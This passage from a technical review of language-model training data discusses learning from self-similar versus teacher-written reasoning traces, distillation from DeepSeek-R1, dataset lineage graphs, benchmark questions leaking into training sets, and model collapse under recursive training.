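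The evidence in the table supports this only in part. The thoroughly flawed solutions had almost the same starting loss as the correct ones, yet the model trained on them scored 8%, so closeness can't make up for worthless content. Paraphrasing lowered perplexity only from 4.00 to 3.87, which seems a small change to explain the larger model's gain of seven points. It may have made the solutions clearer as well as more familiar. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that perplexity and training loss are indirect measures of closeness.

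Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, ran a more controlled test of off-model fine-tuning, in which a model trains on text that a different model wrote. They had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B try each of 100,000 problems eight times, and kept one correct solution for each of the roughly 34,000 problems it solved. They then built three more datasets for the same problems: GPT-5.2's refinements of these solutions, new solutions that GPT-5.2 wrote from scratch, and the reference solutions from NuminaMath. A reward model scored the quality of the solutions.

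The researchers trained the student with ordinary SFT and with a variant called dynamic fine-tuning (DFT). The accuracy figures are averages over five maths tests.

| Source of the solutions | Reward score | Perplexity for the student | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student itself | 1.47 | 1.52 | 22.7% | 37.1% |
| The student, refined by GPT-5.2 | 1.70 | 1.85 | 19.6% | 34.1% |
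| NuminaMath | 1.78 | 1.89 | 16.7% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.2 from scratch | 1.88 | 2.69 | 23.3% | 30.0% |

After DFT, the order is exactly the reverse of the one expected from the reward scores. Qian and colleagues found a similar pattern with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and models from the Llama and DeepSeek families.

However, DFT favours familiar text. It multiplies the loss on each token by the probability the model gives that token. A token with a probability of 0.01, such as "Six" in the earlier example, has only a hundredth of its usual influence on training. The student would therefore learn less from unfamiliar solutions even if they were excellent. With ordinary SFT, GPT-5.2's own solutions did slightly better than the student's, but the student's still beat the refined versions and NuminaMath's. The paradox therefore doesn't depend entirely on DFT, but it is weaker than the DFT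 results suggest. After DFT, about two-thirds of the gap between the student's solutions and the refined ones comes from a single test, Minerva Math.

The differences in style were often tiny. GPT-5.2 wrote formulas with fewer spaces and connecting words than the student did. To separate the effect of style from that of the corrections, Qian and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to repair the logic while copying the student's style. Accuracy was 38.2% with these refinements, compared with 34.1% with the ordinary refinements and 37.1% with the student's unedited solutions. This is the study's best evidence that style affects learning, because the same model made both sets of corrections.

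The new solutions had a perplexity of 1.78, much closer to the ordinary refinements (1.85) than to the student's own writing (1.52), yet they produced a better model than either. They also had a higher reward score than the ordinary refinements. So perplexity doesn't capture everything that makes a solution easy to learn from, and a high reward score isn't harmful in itself. When Qian and colleagues used a large Qwen model for the repairs instead, perplexity fell to 1.46 and accuracy rose to 39.1%.

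### Signs of hollow imitation

A student model that easily picks up its teacher's manner may appear to reason like the teacher when it doesn't. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested this by comparing how much effort models and people put into the same problems. The first phrase in the title refers to a person who tried to copy how people walked in the city of Handan, failed, and forgot how to walk normally.

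The study covered 14 models: DeepSeek-R1, an earlier DeepSeek model, six students distilled from R1, and instruction-tuned versions of the students' six base models. The problems included arithmetic, syllogisms and everyday judgements about causes. For each model, the researchers correlated the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote with the logarithm of the time people took to answer. The correlation averaged 0.64 for R1, 0.34 for its students and 0.53 for the instruction-tuned models, so by this measure distillation made the models' allocation of effort less like people's.

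Hu, Peng and colleagues propose that the students simply multiply the length of their original answers by about 2.44, whatever the problem. That can't be the whole explanation. Multiplying every length by the same number adds a constant to every logarithm, which leaves the correlation unchanged:

$$\mathrm{corr}(\log(2.44\,C), \log R) = \mathrm{corr}(\log C, \log R)$$

Here $C$ is the number of tokens on each problem and $R$ is the human response time. Since the correlation fell, the students must have lengthened some answers more than others. The figure of 2.44 comes from comparing tokens per correct answer across six pairs of models, so it describes their average efficiency, not each response.

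The students were also more accurate than the corresponding instruction-tuned models. All six had a higher average score, and the overall average rose from 85.7% to 90.0%. But they did not learn from R1 which problems need more work. Hu, Peng and colleagues attribute this to imitation, since R1 learned by reinforcement learning. However, R1 is also far larger than any of its students, and the study included no small model that had learned to write long reasoning traces through reinforcement learning, so it can't separate the effects of training method and size.

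*The Emperor's New Reasoning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger sceptical claim. It concludes from experiments with small models that most of the improvement in maths scores after SFT comes from learning the expected format, and that more data doesn't fundamentally change how the models reason. It also found that how well the teacher's output matched the student's existing tendencies mattered more than the teacher's strength, which agrees with the work on closeness.

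In *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (2026), researchers asked models whether the Pythagorean theorem applied to triangles with different angles, sometimes adding the misleading words "right angle" to the question. The theorem requires an angle of exactly 90°, but the models could overlook this condition. The paper argues that ordinary SFT teaches models which words occur together and leaves them to infer the rule. A student model may therefore write a fluent solution without checking whether the theorem applies.

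### Signs of flexible reasoning

Other evidence suggests that students learn more than a format. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, collected all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and had R1 answer each one once. They fine-tuned the Qwen2.5-32B base model on all the answers, including the roughly 15% that were wrong. They compared the resulting model with three that other developers had trained from the same base model by reinforcement learning alone, on 8,000 to 57,000 problems.

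The distilled model scored 61.2% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 50.6% for the best of the three and 16.8% for the base model. The training problems came from the same competition as the test, which probably helped. But the distilled model also led on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, 60.0% to 57.7%. Although the method needs few examples, it depends on the extensive training R1 had already gone through.

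The distilled model wrote "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" about as often as R1, while the base model and the others almost never used such words. To see whether it had learned only the words, Hu, Lu and colleagues prevented it from writing them. Its AIME score fell to 50.3%, level with the best reinforcement-learning model, and its GPQA score fell to 56.0%. It still changed approach and questioned its own work, but less often. By GPT-4o's count, it tried a different approach an average of 4.4 times per AIME response, down from 7.9. In one response, it switched to Chinese to express doubt without the banned English words.

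This is good evidence that the student had learned a habit of reconsidering and not just a vocabulary, but weaker evidence that the habit caused the higher scores. The distilled model's AIME responses averaged about 14,000 tokens, against 7,900 for the best of the other three, so it had more room both to reconsider and to solve the problem. Banning common words may also disrupt a model in ways that have little to do with reasoning. When Li and colleagues removed such words from the training traces instead, average accuracy dropped by only about three points.

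Distilled students also seem to adjust their effort to a test's difficulty. Hu, Lu and colleagues' model wrote about 4,200 tokens per response on MATH problems, less than a third of what it wrote on AIME problems. Li and colleagues' model, trained on correct traces, averaged about 4,000 tokens on MATH and 15,900 on AIME. Such a student can distinguish a competition problem that needs more work from an easier one, even if it is poor at ranking syllogisms by how long people take to solve them.

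Both sets of results most plausibly mean that traces teach a student a way of working, and that how well this works depends on what the student already knows. When Li and colleagues tested eight student models, those that gained little from distillation had also gained little from making many attempts at each problem before training. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* reaches a similar conclusion by examining models' internal features. It reports that SFT repurposes reasoning abilities the base model already has, and that blocking the features shared by the base and fine-tuned models eliminates the reasoning.

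### From learnable data to uniform data

Developers can use the work on closeness to choose the traces that a particular student model will learn from most easily, either by generating them with the student itself or by selecting for low perplexity. This could also make the dataset more uniform.

Part of this narrowing occurred in Qian and colleagues' study, where about 66,000 of the original 100,000 problems dropped out because the student couldn't solve them. The researchers used the same reduced set for every source, so their comparison doesn't measure how much GPT-5.2's solutions to the harder problems would have helped. A student's own traces may be the best way to teach the problems it can already solve, but they may also leave out most of what it needs to learn.

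How much the style narrows would depend on how the developer selects the traces. Suppose a student opens 60% of its solutions with method A, 30% with B and 10% with C, and that all three are equally likely to be correct. If the developer keeps a random correct solution to each problem, as Qian and colleagues did, the shares stay about the same. But suppose the developer generates eight correct solutions to each problem and keeps the one with the lowest perplexity. If solutions by method A always have the lowest perplexity, the developer will choose A whenever it occurs at least once among the eight. The probability of that is

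$$1 - 0.4^8 \approx 0.999$$

Method A then makes up 99.9% of the dataset, although the student used it only 60% of the time. Real perplexities overlap, so the effect would be less extreme but in the same direction.

This calculation is an inference about what selection could do. Chandra, Qian and their colleagues tested which data produces the more accurate model, but not whether choosing that data makes later datasets or models less varied. Olmo 3's answers became less varied after training on two teachers' traces, which is compatible with the concern, but those traces came from other models, not the student.

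There are also reasons to expect less uniformity. Closeness depends on the student model, so developers with different models should prefer different data, though less so if their models already write alike. Unfamiliar text can also be more useful. Qwen2.5-32B almost never wrote "wait" or "alternatively" before Hu, Lu and colleagues trained it on R1's traces, and it improved greatly. A filter that accepted only text resembling the base model's writing might well have rejected those traces.

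The future of human writing as training data is also uncertain. Human solutions did worse than synthetic ones in Chandra and colleagues' experiments, and a developer relying on those results would have little reason to pay for more human solutions. But the student models had at most 9 billion parameters, and the tasks were maths and short programs, where a stronger model can produce thousands of solutions that software can check. No comparable experiment cited here covers law, medicine or advice, where developers still pay people to write.

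Paraphrasing can keep a person's method while changing the wording to suit the student. It made human solutions more useful in every comparison that Chandra and colleagues reported. But it would also replace many writers' wording with the paraphrasing model's, so a dataset could keep a variety of human ideas and still become uniform in style.

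## Datasets built from other datasets

Developers rarely build a demonstration dataset from scratch. NuminaMath, for example, which supplied most of the candidate questions for s1K, is a collection of older problems. A dataset's data lineage is the record of the datasets it was built from, and a root dataset is one with no identified source. Developers usually document only the datasets they used directly, so a fault in a root dataset can reach a dataset whose documentation never mentions that root.

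### What reuse changes and what it keeps

Developers reuse demonstrations in four main ways. They merge whole datasets into a larger one. They rewrite prompts, for instance by turning a word problem about a baker's 6 trays of 8 rolls into one about a florist's 7 buckets of 9 tulips. They keep an old question and have a new teacher model write the reasoning trace. They filter datasets, keeping only the examples that pass some test.

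All four can leave faults in place. A rewritten problem usually keeps the structure of the original. *MemReward* (2026) draws training problems from both GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic, a variant that changes the names and numbers in GSM8K's problems. Using both adds new wording but no new kinds of problem.

Replacing the original solution with a new trace changes the style, but not the question or the reference answer that developers use to check the trace. Suppose a scanning error had changed the answer to the baker's problem from 9 to 6. A developer who keeps only traces that match the reference would discard the correct ones and keep any that arrived at 6.

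*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that NuminaMath contains many wrong questions and answers because much of its text went through scanning and parsing software. The AceReason-Nemotron developers had DeepSeek-R1 try each question up to eight times and kept the questions where the majority answer matched the reference. This removes most wrong reference answers, but also any sound problem that R1 couldn't solve.

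Some faults remain after a dataset is cleaned. *Big-Math* (Albalak, Phung and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 251,000 questions with checkable answers. In *Light-R1* (2025), Wen, Cai and colleagues used it for reinforcement learning and manually inspected problems that their model never solved. More than half of these had reference answers that were wrong or that software couldn't check.

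At least three-quarters of Big-Math's questions come from NuminaMath, but readers of later work that uses Big-Math can easily miss this. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, lists the two as separate sources of prompts and describes Big-Math as drawing on "diverse sources".

### From GSM8K and MATH to later reasoning datasets

One of the best-documented chains starts with GSM8K and MATH. In 2024, NuminaMath combined them with Chinese school exams, olympiad problems, posts from a maths forum and Orca-Math, a set of model-written school problems. According to *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), its makers also generated new problems from MATH and from competition questions. NuminaMath has about 860,000 problems with solutions. Less than 2% come directly from GSM8K and MATH, while the counts in *Big-Math* imply that about 230,000 were generated for NuminaMath.

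The table shows how developers then used NuminaMath.

| Dataset | Source of its maths questions | What its makers did | Maths examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts-114k (January 2025) | Four parts of NuminaMath | Added traces from DeepSeek-R1 | 89,000 |
| OpenR1-Math-220k (February 2025) | NuminaMath 1.5 | Added one to eight R1 traces per question | 220,000 |
| Light-R1 (March 2025) | OpenR1-Math, OpenThoughts, s1K, LIMO, MATH and others | Kept hard questions and added R1 traces | 76,000 |
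| MiroMind-M1 (July 2025) | OpenR1-Math, OpenThoughts, Light-R1 and Synthetic-1 | Merged them and removed overlaps | 719,000 |

MiroMind-M1's four sources overlap heavily. *MiroMind-M1* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the maths questions in Synthetic-1 also came from NuminaMath. R1 wrote the traces in all four sources, so the first-person style that DeepSeek gave R1 could pass directly into MiroMind-M1. Nobody in this chain reports measuring how much of that style carried over.

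The four sources supplied 797,000 traces, and removing duplicates and test questions cut this by about a tenth. The duplicate check compared questions and responses together, so the same question could remain with several traces.

Some of the duplication was already in NuminaMath. Albalak and colleagues found about 3,900 problems with identical text in GSM8K and Orca-Math, roughly half of GSM8K. A looser search for problems with similar meanings flagged nearly all of GSM8K and about two-thirds of MATH. This second result overstates the repetition because the filter was deliberately strict about possible duplicates and could also group unrelated short problems.

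Applying the same filter to several datasets can also leave them all with the same gap in coverage. Big-Math, Synthetic-1 and AceReason-Nemotron all leave out problems that ask for a proof, because software can't easily check the answers. Albalak and colleagues found about 30,000 such problems in NuminaMath's olympiad section alone. Merging the three filtered datasets would produce a larger set of questions that still had hardly any proofs.

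A dataset built from another doesn't always inherit all of it. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) reports that OpenThoughts used four parts of NuminaMath, namely MATH, two sets of competition problems and the forum posts. The paper then reuses the same four parts with a different teacher. OpenThoughts therefore took nothing from NuminaMath's GSM8K section, although a list of its ancestors would include GSM8K.

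### How agents build a lineage graph

Tracing such chains by hand is slow because the information is scattered across papers, code repositories and blog posts. Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, automated the work with several AI agents. They started with 83 popular text datasets on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models and data, and traced each one back to its sources.

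For each dataset, one agent reads its description page and finds links to papers, repositories and blogs. Other agents fetch and summarise those documents. Tracing agents then identify which other datasets the dataset's makers used to build it, leaving out any mentioned only as a test or comparison. They record each source, how the makers used it, the supporting passage and a confidence level.

A final agent merges these records, matches informal names to exact Hugging Face entries and deletes impossible links, such as a source released after the dataset supposedly built from it. People review low-confidence links. The process then repeats for each newly found source, stopping at datasets that predate 2020 or have no identifiable source.

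The 83 starting datasets led to a graph of 430 datasets and 971 links. About half of the datasets (212) are roots.

The graph has some visible errors. It lists the dataset openr1_hard as a root, but *A Practical Two-Stage Recipe for Mathematical LLMs* (2025) describes it as a selection of hard problems from OpenR1-Math. Li, Shang and colleagues acknowledge that agents can invent links and that some documentation is too vague to show how a source was used. They don't give an overall error rate, so it's hard to know how many other links are wrong or missing.

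### Deep and shallow fields

The graph's shape differs between fields. The table combines the graph's figures with those of *OpenDataArena* (2025), an earlier study from the same laboratory in Shanghai, which traced the ancestry of 70 highly ranked datasets and found 411 datasets and 941 links between them. Depth is the number of generations in a dataset's ancestry. Some datasets belong to several fields, so the counts add up to more than 430.

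| Field | Datasets (2026) | Roots (2026) | Links from the same field (2026) | Average depth (2026) | Average depth (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 99 | 38% | 45% | 2.92 | 5.18 |
| Code | 98 | 44% | 33% | 2.12 | 4.15 |
| General | 285 | 68% | 70% | 1.05 | 4.83 |
| Science | 44 | 48% | 16% | 2.82 | 3.71 |

Li, Shang and colleagues conclude that developers of maths datasets repeatedly refine a few existing ones, while developers of general datasets collect from many sources. In their graph, 19 datasets draw directly on MATH, 14 on GSM8K and 13 on NuminaMath, but only seven on FLAN, the most reused general dataset. Science has few datasets of its own, and 84% of the links into science datasets come from other fields.

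Both studies find that maths has the deepest lineages, but general data is the shallowest field in one and the second deepest in the other. The choice of starting datasets may explain part of this difference. Four very large general collections, led by the web-text dataset FineWeb, account for nearly a third of all links in the newer graph. If most of their sources are roots, they would lower the average depth, and that drop would reflect little about how developers build a typical instruction dataset.

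The earlier graph gives a clearer sign of shared ancestry. Tracing back from its ten science datasets reaches 331 of the 411 datasets in the graph. Tracing back from the 30 maths datasets reaches 378, so the two fields share most of their ancestors.

The number of new general roots fell from 41 in 2024 to 5 in 2025, which Li, Shang and colleagues take as a sign that the field has enough basic material. Their method may explain part of the drop, because the agents find a root only if a popular dataset already builds on it, and roots from 2025 had had little time to be reused. Over the same period, the number of new maths datasets built from others rose from 18 to 33, so developers were still publishing, but largely by reworking existing material.

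### Concentration before reasoning datasets

Researchers had noticed a similar concentration in the datasets used to train and test earlier systems. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, analysed dataset use in machine learning papers from 2015 to 2020. For each research task, such as recognising faces, they calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists use for incomes. With a correction for small samples, it is

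$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |x_i - x_j|}{2n(n-1)\bar{x}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of datasets, $x_i$ is the number of times researchers used dataset $i$, and $\bar{x}$ is the average number of uses. The coefficient is 0 if researchers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. If they use one of four datasets nine times and the other three once each, the coefficient is 0.67.

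The median coefficient across tasks had reached 0.60 by 2020. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.11 in five years. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. The rise was weaker in language research, where people created new datasets more often.

These figures count how often researchers used a dataset, while a lineage graph counts how often developers built a new one from it, so comparing the two can't show whether concentration has increased since 2020. Koch and colleagues also point out that some concentration is useful, because shared datasets make results comparable and spare smaller groups the cost of collecting their own.

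### Exact duplication

Merging datasets that share a source can put the same examples into the result twice. Open-instruct-v1 merges Alpaca with Self-Instruct, an older dataset from which Alpaca derives. Li, Shang and colleagues looked for demonstrations with exactly the same instruction, input and output, and measured a redundancy rate of 46.48%.

Duplication matters because fine-tuning teaches a model the frequencies in its data. Suppose a developer merges two datasets of 1,000 traces each, and 90% of the traces in one and 30% in the other begin with method A. In the merged dataset, 60% of traces begin with A. If another source adds a second copy of the first dataset, the share rises to 70%, although nobody chose to give A more weight.

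Open-instruct-v1 is an extreme case of redundancy. Only 17 of the 83 starting datasets had redundancy above 1%, and the tenth highest rate was 3.92%. But the test requires identical responses, so it misses questions reused with new reasoning traces, which are common in reasoning data.

A high rate also doesn't prove that two sources overlapped. Python-Code-23k-ShareGPT has a rate of 19.89%, but Li, Shang and colleagues list it as a root, so it has no sources that could have overlapped.

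Their advice to avoid duplication by leaving out OpenR1-Math when Light-R1 is already in the mix would discard many questions that Light-R1 lacks. They consider Light-R1 a superset of OpenR1-Math, but it has about 76,000 examples and OpenR1-Math has about 220,000. Merging both and removing the duplicates would keep those questions, though some duplicates can remain. Fast-Math-R1's dataset combined about 5,500 examples from OpenR1-Math with the roughly 3,000 in Light-R1's second, harder stage, and had 7,900 problems left after deduplication. The lineage study still found a redundancy rate of 5.3% in it.

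### Inherited test questions

Reuse can also carry benchmark questions into training data, where they inflate later test scores. The lineage study's main example is Caco-1.3M, which contains 1,672 (37.95%) of the 4,406 questions checked from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level benchmark.

Lin, Pei and colleagues (2025) made this dataset, described in *Scaling Code-Assisted Chain-of-Thoughts and Instructions for Model Reasoning*, by turning existing solutions into short programs, training a model to write more programs, and converting these into new problems with solutions. They list MATH, Big-Math and DeepScaleR as their sources of maths problems. They don't list Omni-MATH, but Big-Math contains 58% of its questions and DeepScaleR contains 79%.

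The match is convincing because the study compared the text as well as the documentation. It's less clear how the questions stayed unchanged, since a problem rewritten from a program would seldom match the original word for word. The released dataset probably also includes some original questions from its sources.

Albalak and colleagues openly included Omni-MATH in Big-Math, but removed 500 questions reserved for testing. The overlap therefore contaminates tests on the full benchmark, but not tests on those 500 questions alone. It doesn't affect the main results reported by Lin and colleagues, which come from six other benchmarks.

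Benchmark questions in a training dataset can affect later comparisons between datasets. *OpenDataArena* ranks datasets by training models on them and testing the models on benchmarks that include Omni-MATH (maths) and LiveCodeBench (programming). The dataset AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled ranked first in maths and third in code when used to train one Qwen model. A 2026 study found that this dataset contained 29% of Omni-MATH and 45% of the LiveCodeBench questions the study checked.

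The earlier study attributes the dataset's success to its breadth, but some of that success may come from these leaks. Omni-MATH can't explain the whole maths result. It is one of nine maths benchmarks, so even a rise from 0 to 100 on it would add only about 11 points to the average, and the dataset raised the average by 37.7 points.

Leaked test questions can persist through several generations of datasets. Open-Platypus contains 564 questions from TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems. OpenHermes-2.5, which builds on Open-Platypus, contains 498, and AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, which builds on OpenHermes, contains 371.

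The graph doesn't always show every route between datasets. Light-R1 contains 122 Omni-MATH questions and Fast-Math-R1 contains 214, but the only paths listed for Fast-Math-R1 run through Light-R1, so at least 92 of the 214 must have arrived some other way. One possibility is that NuminaMath and Omni-MATH collected some of the same problems from competition websites.

### A path is not a transmission

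A lineage graph can include only what dataset makers disclose. It misses any source they forgot or chose to hide, and a dataset may look like a root just because its makers wrote a short description. The graph covers public datasets, so it provides little information about the private demonstrations behind most commercial models. The 2026 graph also covers only text.

Even a complete graph of dataset lineage would show only where a bias could have spread. OpenThoughts descends from GSM8K through NuminaMath but uses none of NuminaMath's GSM8K section. The lineage study also lists a path from Omni-MATH through DeepScaleR to LIMO but reports no measured leak along it.

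Test questions and exact copies are the easiest to follow from one dataset to another, because software can match the text. Neither lineage study follows an annotation bias, such as phrasing that crowdworkers copied from their instructions. A new trace might remove such a bias, and a filter that favours a certain style might make it more common.

To find out, researchers would have to count how often the habit appears in the root dataset and in each later one. They would also have to compare these with similar datasets outside the chain, because two datasets can share a habit without sharing an ancestor. For instance, if R1 generated the traces in both, the traces may sound alike even if the questions are unrelated.

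## Training on the output of earlier models, generation after generation

The traces in a new dataset often come from a model that learned from older traces. Repeating this creates a loop in which a model generates responses, a filter or judge selects some of them, and the next model trains on the selection. This loop can cause damage that researchers call model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two stages. In early collapse, a model loses rare content. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

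In the earlier example, 60% of the traces opened with method A, 30% with B and 10% with C. Even if every model in the loop copies the shares in its training data perfectly, the loop can still lose method C by chance, through the sampling settings, or because of a judge's preferences.

### Losing a method by chance

Suppose a developer generates only 20 traces for the next round. Each has a 90% chance of using A or B, so the probability that none of them uses C is

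$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

A model that learns only from these traces assigns C zero probability, so C can't return in any later round. If only one trace contains C, C's share drops to 5%, and the risk of losing it in the next round rises to 36%.

Shumailov and colleagues showed that one method always takes over eventually in this simple setting. A method's chance of taking over equals its original share, so C, which started at 10%, has a 90% chance of disappearing. With 20 traces per round, it takes about 28 rounds on average until only one method remains, according to a standard approximation from population genetics, which describes the same process in genes.

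Larger samples protect common methods much better than rare ones. With 1,000 traces per round, C has practically no chance of being lost in the first round. But a method that appears in only one of those traces has a 37% chance of being absent from the next round and about an 84% chance of disappearing within ten rounds.

The loss is permanent only if each model learns only from its demonstration dataset. But fine-tuning usually starts from a base model that may have learned the method in pretraining, so the method could reappear.

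### Sampling below temperature 1

A temperature below 1 shrinks C's share even in an unlimited sample. If each model copies its data exactly and generates the next dataset at temperature $\tau$, the share of method $m$ after $n$ rounds is

$$q_n(m) = \frac{q_0(m)^{1/\tau^n}}{\sum_{m'} q_0(m')^{1/\tau^n}}$$

Here $q_0(m)$ is the method's original share. At temperature 0.6, each round increases the share of the most common method, whether or not it is the best. The first round cuts C's share to 4%, as in the earlier example. After the second round the three shares are about 87%, 13% and 0.6%, and after the third C has 0.02%.

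Shumailov and colleagues used an extreme version of such sampling in their language model experiment. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They then had it continue every 64-token passage in the training set, and trained the next model on the continuations. They generated these with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random.

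Over the generations, the models' output narrowed and accumulated errors. The models produced more and more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but they also began to produce text that the first model would never have produced. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The experiment can't separate the effects of beam search from those of limited samples or imperfect learning.

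In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) provide a cleaner test of temperature. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model then generated a new set of the same size. The new stories replaced the old ones in one version of the experiment and were added to everything collected so far in the other. The table shows the loss per token on held-out TinyStories text for a model with 9 million parameters.

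| Temperature | First model | Fourth model, data added | Fourth model, data replaced | Tenth model, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |

When new data replaced the old, the loss rose at both temperatures, but by the tenth model it had risen about seven times as much at 0.3 as at the other temperature. When new data was added to the old, the loss fell slightly at both.

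### A judge with fixed tastes

Developers rarely train on everything a model writes. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when a judge with unchanging preferences chooses the training data in every round. If the judge picks from a very large number of candidates each time, the shares change as follows:

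$$q_{n+1}(m) = \frac{q_n(m)\,e^{r(m)}}{\sum_{m'} q_n(m')\,e^{r(m')}}$$

Here $r(m)$ is the score the judge gives to method $m$. Suppose $e^{r}$ is 2 for method A and 1 for the others. A's share then rises from 60% to 75% after one round, 86% after two and 98% after five. If $e^{r}$ is 2 for C and 1 for the others instead, C's share rises from 10% to 78% in five rounds. A judge can therefore make a rare method dominant, which low-temperature sampling never does. Variety still disappears if the loop continues.

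Ferbach and colleagues proved that a loop trained only on selected output converges on the highest-scoring responses. They also showed that $n$ rounds of selection have the same effect as reinforcement learning from human feedback with a penalty of weight $1/n$ for departing from the original model, so the penalty weakens as the number of rounds grows.

Their experiments used an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round the generator made 50,000 images, and a simulated judge kept 2,500 for retraining. When the judge favoured images that a classifier recognised as airplanes, the generator made almost nothing else after ten rounds. In another experiment the judge favoured images that the classifier was confident about, whatever their class. The mix of classes still became increasingly uneven, because some classes are easier for the classifier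 to recognise. By analogy, a judge that rewards clear solutions could favour one solution method without anyone intending it.

Reward models do favour or penalise the styles of particular language models, but only weakly. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on 4,800 responses written by 24 language models. For each of ten language models, they measured how much more probable a response was under that model than under the others, as a sign of how closely it matched the model's style. The average absolute correlation between this measure and the reward was between 0.08 and 0.12 for every reward model.

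The results don't show that reward models prefer the style of the language model they were built from. All five had their strongest positive correlation, from 0.18 to 0.37, with the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although none was built on it. For the four reward models whose base model was among the ten language models, the correlation with that model's style ranged from −0.05 to 0.19. Fein and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Malik and colleagues, which found that reward models rank responses from their own lineage slightly higher on average.

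Some of these correlations may reflect quality, since text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may also be better. But if the preference is partly about style, replacing one of these reward models with another would do little to remove it.

A weak preference takes many rounds to matter. If a judge multiplies the odds of method A by 1.1 each round, method A needs 19 rounds to go from 60% to 90%. With a factor of 2, it needs three.

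### Keeping the original data

The simplest protection is to keep some original data in every round. Suppose half of each training set consists of the original traces and half of new output. Method C's share is then

$$q_{n+1}(C) = \tfrac{1}{2}\times 10\% + \tfrac{1}{2}\times s_n(C)$$

Here $s_n(C)$ is C's share of the new output after sampling and selection. Since $s_n(C)$ can't be negative, C never falls below 5% of the training data. This holds at any temperature, even if a judge rejects every new trace that uses C.

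The table shows C's share of the training data when each model generates at temperature 0.6. In the last column, the developer keeps all earlier data and each round adds a batch as large as the original dataset.

| Round | New output only | Half original, half new | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 3.7% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 5.9% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 5.7% | 4.1% |
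| 10 | almost 0% | 5.6% | 1.7% |

Keeping the data from every round protects C less well than keeping the training set half original, because the original traces become a shrinking share of the total. After ten rounds they make up only one-eleventh of it.

The 5% floor applies only to the training data, so a user who samples at temperature 0.6 would still see C in only about 1.2% of responses. The floor also shrinks with the amount of original data, so keeping 10% guarantees C only a 1% share. It can't protect a method that the original data never contained.

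It is still unclear how much human data a real loop needs. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, calls adding real human data the standard remedy. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small fixed proportions are not enough, although sufficient human data can prevent collapse. In the OPT-125m experiment, performance fell only slightly when a random 10% of the original data was kept, but the experiment measured average performance, not whether rare content survived.

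Gerstgrasser and colleagues explained the benefit of accumulation with linear regression, where each model fits a line to data and then generates new data with random noise. The expected errors after $n$ rounds are

$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\,n \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, $d$ the number of input variables and $T$ the number of data points added per round. With replacement, each round adds the same amount of squared error. With accumulation, round $i$ supplies only $1/i$ of the data, so it adds only $1/i^2$ as much squared error as the first round. The total never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, times the first model's error. After ten rounds, the error is ten times the first model's with replacement and 1.55 times with accumulation.

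A larger dataset explains only part of the benefit of accumulating data. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the stories with an equally large set of purely synthetic ones, the fourth model's loss was 2.18, between the results for replacement and accumulation. According to the theoretical analysis in *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026), however, accumulating old data brings no extra benefit if the number of new samples grows every round.

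A bounded error doesn't guarantee that rare content survives. In the example with all data kept, C loses more than half its share in three rounds, while the average loss for the choice of method rises only from 0.90 to 0.96. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw something similar with a model that generates faces. When data accumulated, the faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear, although the model could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph that contained them.

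Selecting which samples to keep can entirely undo the protection that comes from accumulating data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies selection by a judge with access to only a narrow part of the real data, such as one hospital's records, and models the data as a normal distribution. If all data accumulate without selection and each round adds 200 samples, the paper's formula implies that the distribution keeps about 99% of its original variance on average. If the judge keeps only the samples closest to a fixed target, the variance shrinks towards zero, quickly at first and then more slowly.

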